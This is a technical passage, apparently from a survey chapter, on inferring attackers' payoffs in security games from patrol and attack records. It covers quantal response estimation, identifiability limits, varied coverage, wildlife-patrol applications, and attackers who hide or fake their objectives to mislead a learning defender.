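log(q_j / q_1) = −λ(L_j − L_1) for each deployment other than deployment 1.

Once the frequencies and λ are known, these are m + n − 2 linear equations in the unknown payoffs.

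The choice of behavioural model matters a lot. In the game with two patrols and targets worth 4, 3 and 2, setting λ = 1 gives the following equilibrium.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to both players | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Coverage, Nash | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Coverage, quantal response | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Attack frequency, Nash | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Attack frequency, quantal response | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

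The coverage hardly changes, but the attacks are now spread almost evenly. An analyst who applied the Nash formula 1/a_i to them would conclude that the three targets were worth about the same.

### From counts to weights

A game with ten targets and ten deployments has 100 unknown payoffs but only 18 equations, so Liao and colleagues estimate only the weights on known features, such as the money at a target. They first estimate both players' strategies, most simply by counting how often each action occurs. They then put these estimates into the equations and find the weights by least squares. They treat λ as known.

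Here is a case small enough to work by hand. One patrol guards two targets, and λ = 1. An attack on a covered target is worth 0. An uncovered target is worth θ times the money there, which is 2 units at target 1 and 1 unit at target 2. The analyst wants to find θ, and has a log of 200 nights with one attack each:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nights attacked | 90 | 110 |
| Nights patrolled | 140 | 60 |

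The estimated attack frequencies are 0.45 and 0.55, and the estimated coverage is 0.70 and 0.30. Target 1 is open 30% of the time, so the attacker's average payoff there is 0.30 × 2θ = 0.6θ. At target 2 it is 0.70 × θ = 0.7θ. His equation is

log(0.45/0.55) = 0.6θ − 0.7θ, or −0.201 = −0.1θ,

which gives θ = 2.01. If the defender covers target 1, she loses 0.55θ on average, and if she covers target 2, she loses 0.45 × 2θ = 0.9θ. Her equation is

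log(0.70/0.30) = 0.9θ − 0.55θ, or 0.847 = 0.35θ,

which gives θ = 2.42. Least squares combines the two:

θ = (0.1 × 0.201 + 0.35 × 0.847) / (0.1² + 0.35²) = 2.39.

If θ is really 2, we would expect about 93 attacks on target 1 and 138 patrols there, so this log is fairly typical.

Under the zero-sum assumption, the same θ appears in both equations, so the defender's moves also help to estimate the attacker's payoffs. In this example, the defender's equation gets 0.35²/(0.1² + 0.35²), or 92%, of the weight. The estimate from the attacker's equation is sensitive to small changes in the data because the two targets are almost equally good to him. If the patrol had covered target 1 on 130 nights instead of 140, his equation alone would have given θ = −4, which would imply that he disliked money. The defender's equation alone would have given 1.77, and the combined estimate would have been 1.65.

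Liao and colleagues prove that the squared error in the estimated payoff table shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations, and grows roughly with m² + n². The guarantee applies only when the sampling error is smaller than the probability of the rarest action. For example, a target that the attacker would hit once in a thousand nights will probably be missing from 200 nights of records, and the method then has to take the logarithm of zero.

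### When the weights are not unique

With d unknown weights, the equations have a single solution if and only if d of them are independent, which is the method's rank condition. This requires d to be at most m + n − 2, but meeting that bound does not guarantee that d of the equations are independent.

If the three values in the three-target game are the unknown weights, there are four equations for three unknowns, and the quantal response frequencies in the table above determine the values as 4, 3 and 2. But if all three targets have the same value, both players spread their choices evenly whatever that value is, so the equations hold equally well whether each target is worth 1 or 100. As λ grows and the players become more rational, each target's attack frequency approaches its exposure, as in the Nash equilibrium. The defender's equations then become copies of the attacker's, and only the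 ratios between the values can be recovered.

When the condition fails, Liao and colleagues report a set of weights instead of a single answer. The set contains every choice of weights that satisfies the equations to within a tolerance and is not too large overall. They set the tolerance wide enough to include all the truly feasible weights with high probability and shrink it as data accumulate, so the set converges on the feasible weights at a rate of about 1/√N. For analysts who need one answer, they suggest the weights that fit with the smallest sum of squares. This makes the calculation stable, but there is no particular reason to expect an attacker's weights to be small.

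Their simulations cover both cases, with λ = 0.5, between a thousand and a million observations, and 100 repetitions at each sample size. In a 4-by-6 game with two weights, 0.8 and −0.6, the rank condition held, and the errors in the weights and payoffs fell at close to the predicted rate of 1/√N. In a 6-by-6 game with six weights, too few of the ten equations were independent. Even with a million observations, the estimated weights did not converge to the true ones, although the strategies they implied did. An analyst who judged the estimate by how well it reproduced the players' behaviour could not have told that the payoffs were wrong.

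### Games played over many steps

Real intrusions usually take several moves. An intruder may break into a web server because he wants what is on it, or because it leads to the database. His choice depends on the immediate payoff plus the expected value of later moves, so solving the quantal response equations gives only this sum.

Liao and colleagues separate the immediate payoff from the value of later play by working backwards. At the last step nothing follows, so the sum is the immediate payoff. At the step before, they use the data to estimate how each pair of moves changes the state of the game, calculate what the next step is worth on average, and subtract that from the sum. They repeat this until they reach the start. The payoff at a given step is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and at every later one. The basic method also needs data on every state, since it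 estimates the strategies separately in each. A variant assumes that the strategies depend on a few known features, so that data from common states can help estimate the strategies in rare ones.

They tested the approach on a simulated game with six steps, four states and five actions per player, again with 100 repetitions.

| Sample size | Error in payoffs | Error in strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
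| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

There are 100 payoffs at each step, one for each state and pair of actions, so an overall error of 1.44 means a typical payoff is off by about 0.14. Liao and colleagues conclude that the method is consistent and uses data efficiently. The strategy errors support this conclusion, since ten times as much data cut them by 66%, close to the 68% that a 1/√N rate implies. But the payoff errors fell by only 41%, and doubling the sample from 50,000 to 100,000 reduced them by just 8%. The conditions are also favourable, because the simulated players follow the same equations that the method inverts, and the analyst knows λ and the right features.

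Passing a rank condition doesn't guarantee a precise estimate either. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) study how a player's payoffs depend on a rival's actions when the analyst can observe the rival following several different policies. A rival who acts with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three periods technically provides three conditions, but they are too similar to carry much information. In the simplest case, a tenfold reduction in the variation requires about a hundred times as much data to reach the same precision. In their study of American Airlines' decisions to enter routes where Southwest also operates, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so its behaviour varied little. Even for the best-measured effect that depended on the rival, the range of plausible values was about six times as wide as the range of observed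 behaviour. A defender who rarely changes her patrols creates the same problem for estimating attackers' payoffs.

### Fitting a game by gradient descent

Ling and colleagues fitted quantal response games by trial and improvement before Liao and colleagues reduced the problem to linear equations. After each guess at the payoffs, their 2018 program computes the equilibrium, then solves just one more system of linear equations to find how the equilibrium would shift if each payoff rose slightly. It then adjusts the guess to make the observed moves more probable. Ling and colleagues fixed λ at 1 throughout.

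Ling and colleagues' approach is slower than least squares, but it can learn from one player's moves alone. Liao and colleagues need both players' frequencies, because each player's frequencies appear in the other's equations. Ling and colleagues can calculate the missing player's strategy from the proposed payoffs. This is an advantage because, as their poster on the work says, an analyst is unlikely to have data from both sides. However, the method then relies more heavily on the zero-sum assumption to make up for the missing player's data.

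They tested the program on three simulated games, including a version of rock-paper-scissors whose payoffs depended on two observable features. The program's estimates improved greatly with more data, but with only 200 observations they could become less accurate as it trained.

Another example was a simple poker game with four cards and an unevenly stacked deck. The program had to estimate from the players' betting how likely each card was. These estimates reflect how often the players *believe* each card comes up, whereas counting the dealt cards would give the actual frequencies. The same distinction matters in security, since an attacker chooses targets based on what he thinks they contain.

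The security game had two targets and five defensive resources, and the program was given only the defender's allocations. Each resource on a target independently stopped an attack half the time, so each extra one added less protection than the last. The targets' values were random numbers between 0 and 2. The attacker struck once in one version and twice in another. In the two-strike version, a failed first strike suggested to him that the target was well guarded, and he could switch to the other. The program generally recovered the values more accurately with more data. The exceptions were one of the two-strike experiments and rock-paper-scissors, where more data improved the predicted strategies but not the estimated payoffs. Liao and colleagues later found the same pattern in simulations.

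Neither method extends easily beyond zero-sum games, partly because other games can have several quantal response equilibria. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that guarantees only one. The condition allows any number of players, and each action can carry a fixed cost that does not depend on what the others do. This is useful for security games, where the cost of mounting an attack often breaks the zero-sum assumption. But the condition still restricts how the players affect each other's payoffs. In an ordinary two-player game, where each side's average payoff from an action does not depend on how often that side uses it, the game must be zero-sum apart from the fixed costs.

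Yu and colleagues also extend the gradient method to games that meet their condition. They use it to design incentives rather than to explain observed behaviour, and they fit no data from real players. In one example, four simulated rovers would drive straight across a field and collide in the middle, and the method finds costs that make them all circle the same way.

### What happens when the game is not zero-sum

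The least-squares formula shows what goes wrong when the assumption is false. Write the attacker's equations as Aθ = y and the defender's as Bθ = z, where A and B contain the coefficients and y and z contain the log-odds divided by λ, with the defender's signs reversed. The estimate is

θ̂ = (AᵀA + BᵀB)⁻¹ (Aᵀy + Bᵀz).

Now let θ_A be the weights that describe the attacker's gains and θ_D the weights that describe the defender's losses. If both players follow quantal response to their own payoffs, then y = Aθ_A and z = Bθ_D. With unlimited data, the estimate becomes

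θ̂ = (AᵀA + BᵀB)⁻¹ (AᵀA θ_A + BᵀB θ_D).

If θ_A and θ_D are equal, this gives the right answer. Otherwise, the estimate is a compromise that generally matches neither player, and more data make the analyst more confident in it without correcting the error. It is weighted towards the player whose equations have the larger coefficients. The zero-sum assumption is therefore most dangerous when the attacker's choices provide little information about his payoffs, which is also when the analyst most needs the defender's choices to help estimate them.

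With a single weight, the estimate is a weighted average. In the two-target game, suppose the attacker's true weight is 1 and the defender's is 3. In equilibrium, he attacks target 1 about 45% of the time and she covers it about 74% of the time. The coefficients are −0.21 and 0.34, and the estimate is 2.45, more than twice the attacker's true weight. Yet the game is strictly competitive, since measuring her losses in units three times as large would make it zero-sum. The method doesn't allow this rescaling because it gives both players the same λ, so a difference in units looks like a difference in behaviour. The same bias would appear in a zero-sum game if the defender's λ were three times the attacker's.

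With several weights, the compromise need not lie between the two sets of true values. In the reversed three-target game, the attacker values the targets at 2, 3 and 4 and the defender loses 4, 3 and 2. With λ = 1, he attacks them with frequencies 0.23, 0.31 and 0.46, and she covers each about two-thirds of the time. Fitting one set of values to both players by least squares gives −3.97, −2.98 and −1.99, which would mean that the attacker prefers being caught to succeeding at any target.

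The two players' equations explain this strange result. Because the targets are almost equally exposed, the attacker's equations determine only the differences between his values, which rise by about 1 from each target to the next. The attack frequencies almost exactly balance the defender's losses, so her equations determine only the ratio of the values, 4 : 3 : 2. Only values close to −4, −3 and −2 fit both. The fit looks good because none of the four equations is off by more than 0.05, far less than the sampling error in a log of 200 attacks. If the analyst rules out negative values, the best fit is 0, 0.53 and 0.70, which puts the targets in the right order for the attacker but implies that target 1 is worth nothing to him.

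Fitting the attacker's equations alone would avoid the bias, but there are only m − 1 of them, which in the three-target game means two equations for three values. The defender can get more equations by changing her coverage. Ling and Oh's *Learning Attacker Utilities in Nested-Logit Security Games* builds on a result by Nika Haghtalab and colleagues that three different coverages are enough, whatever the defender's own payoffs are. Suppose the attacker's average payoff at each target changes linearly with that target's coverage. Each target then has an unknown slope and intercept, but only differences between the intercepts affect his choices, so n targets have 2n − 1 unknowns. Each coverage supplies n − 1 equations, so two coverages fall one equation short, and three provide enough if they differ sufficiently at every target.

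Ling and Oh also relax the logit formula, which is known to handle similar targets poorly. In that formula, the ratio of attacks on two targets does not depend on what other targets exist. If a city opens a second metro station much like its first, the formula predicts that attacks on the airport and the old station will fall by the same percentage, although the new station would probably draw most of its attacks from the old one. Ling and Oh instead group similar targets and give each group its own rationality parameter. In a small simulation with four targets in two groups, they recovered the payoffs reasonably well when they knew these parameters, but they estimated the parameters themselves poorly.

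## How far the data can pin the payoffs down

More data reduces sampling error, but no amount of data can distinguish between two sets of payoffs that predict the same behaviour. Which sets cannot be distinguished depends on the model of behaviour and on how much the defender's coverage has varied.

### Strong motives and careless choices

Under Nash equilibrium, all-zero payoffs fit any record, and the true payoffs divided by a thousand fit as well as the true ones. Quantal response seems to remove this problem if the analyst knows λ. An attacker with all-zero payoffs would then hit every target equally often, so a record with uneven frequencies rules those payoffs out.

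If λ is unknown, the problem returns, because the quantal response formula contains only the product of λ and the payoffs. An attacker with λ = 1 who values three targets at 4, 3 and 2 behaves exactly like one with λ = 10 who values them at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The first values the targets ten times as much but chooses less carefully. This difference doesn't matter to a defender who only has to place patrols, since both attackers would respond identically to any coverage, but it does matter if she wants to know whether a fine of a given size would deter him. Taking λ from laboratory experiments helps only a little. Wu and colleagues cite estimates between 4 and 16 for payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, which leaves the size of the payoffs uncertain by a factor of four.

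Virk and colleagues estimate payoffs and λ together in zero-sum games. Their method requires the rank condition, play that is not uniform, and the size of the payoff weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), which must be known from outside the data. Least squares gives the weights multiplied by λ. Dividing the size of this estimate by the known size of the weights gives λ, and dividing the estimate by λ gives the weights.

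In simulated games with ten actions per player, five weights of overall size 1, and 10,000 observations, the method's average error in the weights was 0.124. The method of Liao and colleagues, which needs λ as an input, had an error of 0.140 with the correct value, 0.50 with twice that value and 1.04 with half of it. Nearly all of the last two errors comes from estimating the weights at the wrong scale. Doubling λ halves the estimated weights, which gives an error of 0.5 when their true size is 1, and halving λ doubles them, which gives an error of 1.

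So the method still cannot estimate the players' rationality, λ, from the data alone, because the estimate depends on the assumed size of the stakes. When Virk and colleagues assumed stakes between a tenth and ten times their true size, the estimate of λ was wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights stayed accurate. An analyst who knows what one kind of loot sells for could use its price to set the scale. The method also gives both players the same λ, so it is still biased when the players' true λ values differ.

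### Opposite rankings from the same record

A quantal attacker's choices depend only on the differences between his average payoffs. Adding the same amount to all of them does not change his choices, but it can reverse the apparent ranking of the targets.

Take the game with two patrols and three targets, with coverage of 10/13, 9/13 and 7/13 and attack frequencies of 3/13, 4/13 and 6/13. Suppose the analyst knows that λ = 1 and that a failed attack is worth 0. If u_i is the attacker's value for target i, taking logarithms of the quantal response formula gives

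(1 − c_i)u_i = ln a_i + k.

Here k is the logarithm of the formula's denominator. It is the same for every target, and the analyst cannot observe it. Each choice of k gives a set of values that reproduces the attack frequencies exactly.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if k = 3 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Value if k = 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Value if k = 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

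Any of the three targets could be the attacker's favourite. It is target 3 if k is below about 1.99, target 1 if k is above about 2.33, and target 2 in between. Raising k by 1 adds 1/(1 − c_i) to the value of target i, which is 4.3 for target 1 and 2.2 for target 3, so the best-guarded target gains most. The record is consistent with a highly motivated attacker whom the patrols keep away from target 1, or a weakly motivated one who never valued it much.

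In Nash equilibrium, these frequencies gave a definite ratio of 4 : 3 : 2 because we assumed that a perfectly rational attacker must be exactly indifferent among the targets. The quantal values approach the same ratio as k grows, but the record contains no evidence that k is large.

We could determine k if we knew how often the attacker chooses not to attack. If not attacking is worth 0 to him, he makes that choice about 5% of the time when k = 3 and about 17% of the time when k = 1.6. But logs do not record attacks that he considered and decided against.

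Sampling error adds to the uncertainty at well-guarded targets that attract few attacks. Suppose a target has 90% coverage and receives 10 of 1,000 attacks. Chance typically moves a count of 10 by about 3, which changes its logarithm by about 0.3. To get the target's value, the analyst divides by its exposure of 0.1, so the error grows to about 3, as large as many of the values in the table.

### Reporting every answer that fits

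An analyst can report every payoff assignment that fits the data instead of choosing one. Barbara and colleagues study this *feasible payoff set* for two players in Nash equilibrium, with all payoffs between −1 and 1. The analyst can later narrow the set with new information, or check whether a conclusion holds for every assignment in it.

The zero-sum assumption keeps only the members of the set in which one player's payoffs are the negatives of the other's. This can make the set much smaller. In the game with two patrols, each player has three covered and three uncovered payoffs, which makes 12 unknowns. Each player's indifference gives two equations, so eight numbers remain free. If the game is zero-sum, the same four equations apply to only six unknowns. The two numbers left free are the scale and the constant. Once the analyst has chosen them, he can work out every payoff, and he no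 longer has to know what a failed attack is worth. Payoffs of 14 and −3 at target 1 fitted the coverage as well as 4 and 0 did, but they are now impossible, because a defender with so much at stake at that target would move her patrols there.

The same assumption also produces a unique answer when it is false. In the reversed game, the attacker values successful attacks at 2, 3 and 4 and failed ones at 0. With payoffs in the same units as the defender's losses and the lowest set to 0, a zero-sum fit to both players' frequencies gives 4, 3.9 and 3.4 for success and 0, 0.9 and 1.4 for failure. These payoffs make both players exactly indifferent, so the fit is perfect, but they rank the targets in the wrong order. An analyst could detect the mistake only by knowing from another source what a failed attack is worth to the attacker.

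With a finite sample, the analyst also has to estimate the feasible set, and rare actions can make this impossible under exact equilibrium. In Barbara and colleagues' 2-by-2 example, restated in terms of attacks, the defender always uses the same deployment, and the attacker chooses between two targets whose payoffs to him under that deployment are u_1 and u_2. The feasible set contains every pair with u_1 ≤ u_2 if he never attacks target 1, but only pairs with u_1 = u_2 if he attacks it with some tiny probability π.

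The pair u_1 = −1, u_2 = 1 belongs to the first set. The nearest member of the second set is u_1 = u_2 = 0, which differs by 1 in both payoffs, half the width of the scale. The analyst needs about 3,000 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one attack on target 1 if π is one in a thousand, and about 3 million if it is one in a million. The same problem arises in zero-sum games.

If every action a player uses has at least a known probability π_min, and each player has n actions, the number of observations needed is roughly

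log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where ε is the permitted error in the set and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. The first term is the cost of seeing every action at least once, and the second is the cost of measuring the frequencies. With ten actions, a π_min of 1%, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the terms are about 300 and 1,300. These are only orders of magnitude, since the formula omits constant factors.

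Another approach is to assume only an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than α by deviating. An attacker who hits a poor target with probability π loses π times the gap in value. If that loss is less than α, the rare attacks provide no information about the gap. The two sets in the 2-by-2 example then coincide once π is small enough, and the jump disappears. For small errors, the number of observations needed is about (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α), so halving α doubles the data required. A larger α makes the set easier to estimate but also bigger, since more payoffs are compatible with the same play.

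Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than constant or logarithmic factors. The rates are the same for zero-sum and general-sum games, so the zero-sum assumption gives the analyst a smaller set but doesn't reduce the worst-case amount of data needed to find it.

### Changing the coverage

Observing attacks under a second coverage would show which of the reversed rankings is right. Suppose the defender switches to covering each target two-thirds of the time. If k is 3, the attacker will hit target 1 in 43% of his attacks and target 3 in 23%. If k is 1.6, the figures will be 26% and 39%. A hundred attacks would usually be enough to distinguish the two values of k.

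Two coverages suffice here because a failed attack is known to be worth 0. When failed attacks have unknown payoffs too, the defender needs a third, and Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, in *Three Strategies to Success*, show how to use it. They write the attacker's average payoff at target i as w_i c_i + b_i, with λ absorbed into the slope w_i and the intercept b_i. When the coverage changes from c to c′, the log-ratio of attacks on targets i and n changes by

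w_i(c′_i − c_i) − w_n(c′_n − c_n).

The intercepts b_i cancel, leaving one equation in two unknown slopes. A third coverage gives a second equation, so the analyst can solve for both slopes and then use the original frequencies to find the intercepts, up to a shared constant.

The three coverages have to differ in the right way. If the defender moves 10% of her coverage from one target to another and then moves another 10% between the same two, the second step merely repeats the first equation. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore use two measures of difference. One, ν, is the smallest change at any target between any two of the coverages. The other, s, is the smallest value, over all targets i other than n, of

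|(c_i − c′_i)(c_n − c″_n) − (c_n − c′_n)(c_i − c″_i)|,

which is zero if the three coverages lie on a line. If every target receives at least a share ρ of the attacks, a number of attacks proportional to

(1/ρ) × (1/(ενs))² × log(n/δ)

at each coverage is enough to learn every payoff function to within ε, with probability 1 − δ.

This bound is too pessimistic when the differences are small. Making all the differences ten times smaller divides νs by a thousand and multiplies the bound by a million. In the exact solution, however, the errors in the slopes grow only tenfold, which a hundred times as much data would offset. Liu and Lin found the same rate for dynamic games. They also show that the amount of data needed grows faster when a payoff depends on the joint behaviour of two independent rivals. For example, if an intruder profits only when a company and its supplier are both off guard,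 ten times less variation in their behaviour can require ten thousand times as much data.

In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, Haghtalab and colleagues needed about 2,000 attacks at each of three coverages to predict attack probabilities to within 0.02. They consider this realistic for wildlife protection, where rangers in some areas find more than a thousand snares a year, but at that rate it would take about six years to collect all 6,000. Learning was much slower when the coverages were chosen at random than when they were clearly different. Using clearly different coverages also helped with data from human subjects, who had faced five coverages in each game. Fitting the model to the three most different coverages predicted the attacks better than fitting it to the three most similar in 19 of 22 games in one data set and 7 of 8 in another, although each game had only 30 to 50 attacks.

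Wu and colleagues extend the idea to games in which the attacker's payoff can differ for every combination of target and deployment. If the defender has m deployments, m linearly independent mixtures of them are enough, however many targets the attacker has. The number of observations required is proportional to m log(mn/δ)/(ρε²), where n is now the number of attacker actions and ε is the permitted error multiplied by λ.

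How much we can learn from an attacker's mistakes depends on λ. Suppose one target is worth 0.5 less to him than another. With λ = 1 he picks the less valuable one 38% of the time, with λ = 8 about 2% of the time, and with λ = 16 about once in 3,000 attacks. At λ = 16, ρ is tiny and learning is nearly as hard as with perfect rationality. Learning is also slow when λ is very low, because he chooses almost at random and his choices barely reflect his preferences. Wu and colleagues find both effects in simulations where they assume λ is known.

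Their simulations also favour a few coverages with many observations each over many coverages with few. Haghtalab and colleagues draw a similar lesson for existing records. Rangers know where they went but not the probabilities behind their routes, so an analyst has to group patrols into periods, such as a single winter, and treat each period as one coverage. A few long periods may work best. All these methods assume that the attacker has noticed the current coverage and responds to it without trying to mislead the defender.

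### What experimenting costs the defender

The simplest method that Wu and colleagues propose has the defender use each pure deployment in turn. In the game with two patrols, she leaves each target in turn completely open for long enough to collect data. If both sides value the targets at 4, 3 and 2 and the attacker has λ = 1, the defender loses an average of about 2.7 per attack over the three periods, compared with 0.92 under her equilibrium coverage. Covering all three targets equally would reduce her loss to 1.07 per attack, but she would learn less.

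Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, build this trade-off into the choice of each move. They measure how informative a move would be by its Fisher information, which is higher when a small change in the unknown payoffs would noticeably change the opponent's responses. In each round, the leader minimises her estimated cost minus a bonus for information, and the bonus shrinks to zero as she learns. In their simulations, she reached the Stackelberg equilibrium faster this way than without active exploration. In a security game, learning the payoffs and minimising cost may conflict little. When a quantal attacker chooses between two targets, his choices are most informative if he is equally likely to attack either, and the defender's minimax coverage also makes him indifferent between them.

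Some loss is unavoidable even for a defender who knows every possible attacker's payoffs but not which attackers will come or how many targets they will hit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, compare the defender's results over T rounds with those of the best single coverage in hindsight. Their method keeps the expected shortfall to the order of √T, and they prove that no method can guarantee slower growth. At that rate, when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, the total shortfall grows tenfold and the shortfall per round falls to a tenth. The guarantee is therefore more useful for a website that faces thousands of attacks a day than for an embassy that is rarely attacked.

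In the early rounds of learning, rangers lose animals to poachers and trees to loggers. Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2020) warn in *Dual-Mandate Patrols* that managers may abandon a system that performs badly while it learns. Relying only on past records is also slow. In their simulation, built from real poaching data, it took six years of records to identify the ten most important of 100 sites accurately. Their method speeds up learning by assuming that sites with similar terrain and wildlife attract similar numbers of poachers.

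Cautious patrol planning can also leave gaps in the data unfilled. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) finds that predictions for Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda are least certain in the southeast, where patrols have been rare. Its planner can reduce patrols where predictions are uncertain, which makes the plan more robust but leaves those areas unexplored. The paper notes that rangers could use the same uncertainty map to decide where to collect more data.

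Exploratory patrols sometimes find snares while they gather data. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes two tests of PAWS, a system that predicts poaching and plans patrols. In the first, rangers went to two seldom-patrolled areas that PAWS had marked as hotspots. They found three sets of snares in a month, a better result than in 91% of earlier months. In the second, which lasted eight months, rangers went to 27 areas, some with high predicted risk and some with low. The low-risk visits used time that could have gone to hotspots, but they let the rangers check whether those areas really had little poaching or only seemed to because nobody went there.

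## Attackers who hide or fake their objective

An attacker who knows that the defender is studying him may give up something now if misleading her will help him later. He can *hide* his objective and keep her uncertain by choosing moves that reveal little about it. He can also *fake* an objective by acting as an attacker with different payoffs would, so that she becomes confident of something false. Zhang and colleagues cite Operation Fortitude, in which the Allies led Germany to expect the 1944 invasion of France at Calais instead of Normandy.

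### Hiding an objective

Hiding an objective usually means giving up some performance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers a radar whose adversary wants to infer what the radar is optimising, in order to predict its behaviour and jam it. The adversary checks the radar's choices against a set of inequalities that any utility maximiser must satisfy. The radar can make its objective hard to identify by making choices that only barely satisfy these inequalities, but it then performs slightly worse.

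The radar's adversary only watches, whereas a defender also acts on what she learns. Zhang and colleagues' *non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* treats this as a zero-sum game over many stages, in which only the attacker knows his intent θ. Let b(θ) be the probability that an observer gives to intent θ, and let π(a | θ) be the probability that an attacker with this intent makes move a in the current situation. After seeing a, the observer should replace b(θ) with

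b′(θ) = π(a | θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ π(a | θ′) b(θ′).

If attackers with every intent are equally likely to make the move, b does not change and the attacker has revealed nothing. The value of the game depends on b as well as on the state of the network, s:

v(s, b) = max min [immediate payoff + γ × average of v(s′, b′)],

where the attacker maximises, the defender minimises, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Each move therefore affects him both through what he gains now and through what it reveals.

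The defender cannot use this formula to calculate b′ because it requires the attacker's strategy, π, which she doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues solve this with an artificial "dual" game, in which the attacker chooses his own intent and receives a bonus that depends on his choice. The defender tracks a bonus for each intent instead of a probability, and updates the bonuses using only the moves she sees. Her best strategy in the dual game is also her best strategy in the original game.

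Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a thief who visits either a museum or a gallery on each of two nights, while a guard watches one of them. The museum is worth θ to him and the gallery 1 − θ, and the guard's presence halves his chance of success. His true θ is 2/3. If the guard relies on an old log and infers θ = 1/3 from it, she watches the gallery both nights, and he earns 2/3 a night at the museum, or 4/3 in total. A guard who learns from his visits tosses a coin on the first night to choose where to watch. He visits the museum and earns 1/2 on average, but this reveals his preference. She watches the museum on the second night, so he earns 1/3, and his total falls to 5/6.

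However, the thief could do better against this second guard. If he visits the gallery first, he averages only 1/4 that night, but she then watches the gallery and he earns 2/3 at the museum, for a total of 11/12. She should therefore not fully trust what she saw. If she considers θ = 1/3 and θ = 2/3 equally likely, her best plan for the second night is to watch the building he visited on the first night with probability 7/8 and the other building with probability 1/8. His best plan, whatever his θ is, is to choose the first night's building by tossing a coin. He then averages 7/8 in total, and she learns nothing about θ from his first visit.

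Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of repeated zero-sum games in which only one player knows the payoffs. In a very long game, that player can reveal all, part or none of his information, and the theory gives the best average payoff he can secure. In the museum game, the attacker does best by keeping his preference secret. If he splits his nights equally between the buildings whatever θ is, he averages 3/8 a night over the two possible values of θ, and even an endless log of his visits contains no information about his preference. If he always goes to the building he prefers, the guard soon learns his preference and limits him to 1/3. In other games, the informed player does better to reveal what he knows at once.

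Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated network intrusions. They represented each network as a graph whose nodes are conditions an intruder can bring about and whose links are the exploits that lead from one condition to another. At each stage, the attacker tried exploits while the defender blocked some of them. On random graphs with 6 to 10 nodes, the attacker got a lower payoff against a defender who used this method than against one who relied on payoffs inferred from earlier equilibrium play. Zhang and colleagues suggest the attacker can deceive the defender only for a limited time before he has to pursue his real goal.

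This comparison favours their method because the rival defender stops learning once the game begins, even though the attacker's goal may have changed since the earlier play. To keep the game zero-sum, they also count each player's costs as gains for the other, which is not how most intruders see it.

### Posing as a zero-sum opponent

An attacker can gain more by faking his objective than by hiding it, because faking lets him steer the defender towards a particular coverage. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) raised the problem for Stackelberg games in general, and *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) analysed it for security games. In that second paper, the defender learns the attacker's payoffs by varying her coverage and watching his responses, then commits to the Stackelberg coverage for the type she has learned.

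In their example, one guard protects targets A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds at either target and 0 if it fails. The attacker gains 3 from a success at A, 1 from a success at B and nothing from a failure. If the attacker responds honestly, the defender covers A three-quarters of the time, which makes him indifferent between the targets, and he attacks A. If he instead behaves as if A were worth only 1, she splits her coverage evenly and he still attacks A.

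| | Honest attacker | Attacker who pretends A is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of A and B | 3/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Attacker's average payoff | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| Defender's average loss | 1/4 | 1/2 |

His lie doubles both his payoff and her loss. The pretended values make the game zero-sum, which fits a general pattern that Gan and colleagues prove. They assume that each resource can protect any single target, that the attacker sees the coverage, and that he can imitate any type that prefers a successful attack to a failed one. Under these assumptions, whatever his true payoffs are, at least one of his optimal disguises leads the defender to a maximin strategy (Theorem 3). If her maximin coverage of every target is also strictly between 0 and 1, every optimal disguise leads her to this coverage, and one optimal disguise is the type whose payoffs are the exact negatives of hers (Theorem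 4).

In the proof of the second theorem, the attacker wants as little coverage as possible on the target he attacks, but no lie can push that coverage below the target's maximin level. Whatever type the defender thinks she faces, she could play her maximin strategy, so she never settles for less than her maximin payoff. She would get less if he attacked a target covered below its maximin level. Posing as a zero-sum opponent lowers every target's coverage to this level at once. A zero-sum attacker would then be indifferent among the targets, so the liar can attack the one he really prefers and still behave like the type he claims to be.

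The same thing happens in the game with two patrols where the defender's losses are 4, 3 and 2 and the attacker's values are 2, 3 and 4. If he is honest, he attacks target 3, gaining 12/13 while she loses 6/13. If he behaves as if his values were 4, 3 and 2, she learns the reverse of his true ranking and covers target 3 only 7/13 of the time instead of 10/13. He still attacks it, but now he gains 24/13 and she loses 12/13.

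Nguyen and Xu (2019) proved the maximin result separately in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*. One of their examples shows why the extra condition in Theorem 4 matters. The defender has one guard for three targets, and her maximin coverage is 2/3, 1/3 and 0. An honest attacker would face equal coverage and get a payoff of 1/3 at target 3, but a liar can get 1 there because the defender leaves it unguarded. However, a true zero-sum opponent would not attack target 3, since the defender loses nothing even if an attack there is unopposed. The liar therefore has to imitate a type that is zero-sum at the first two targets but more interested in the third.

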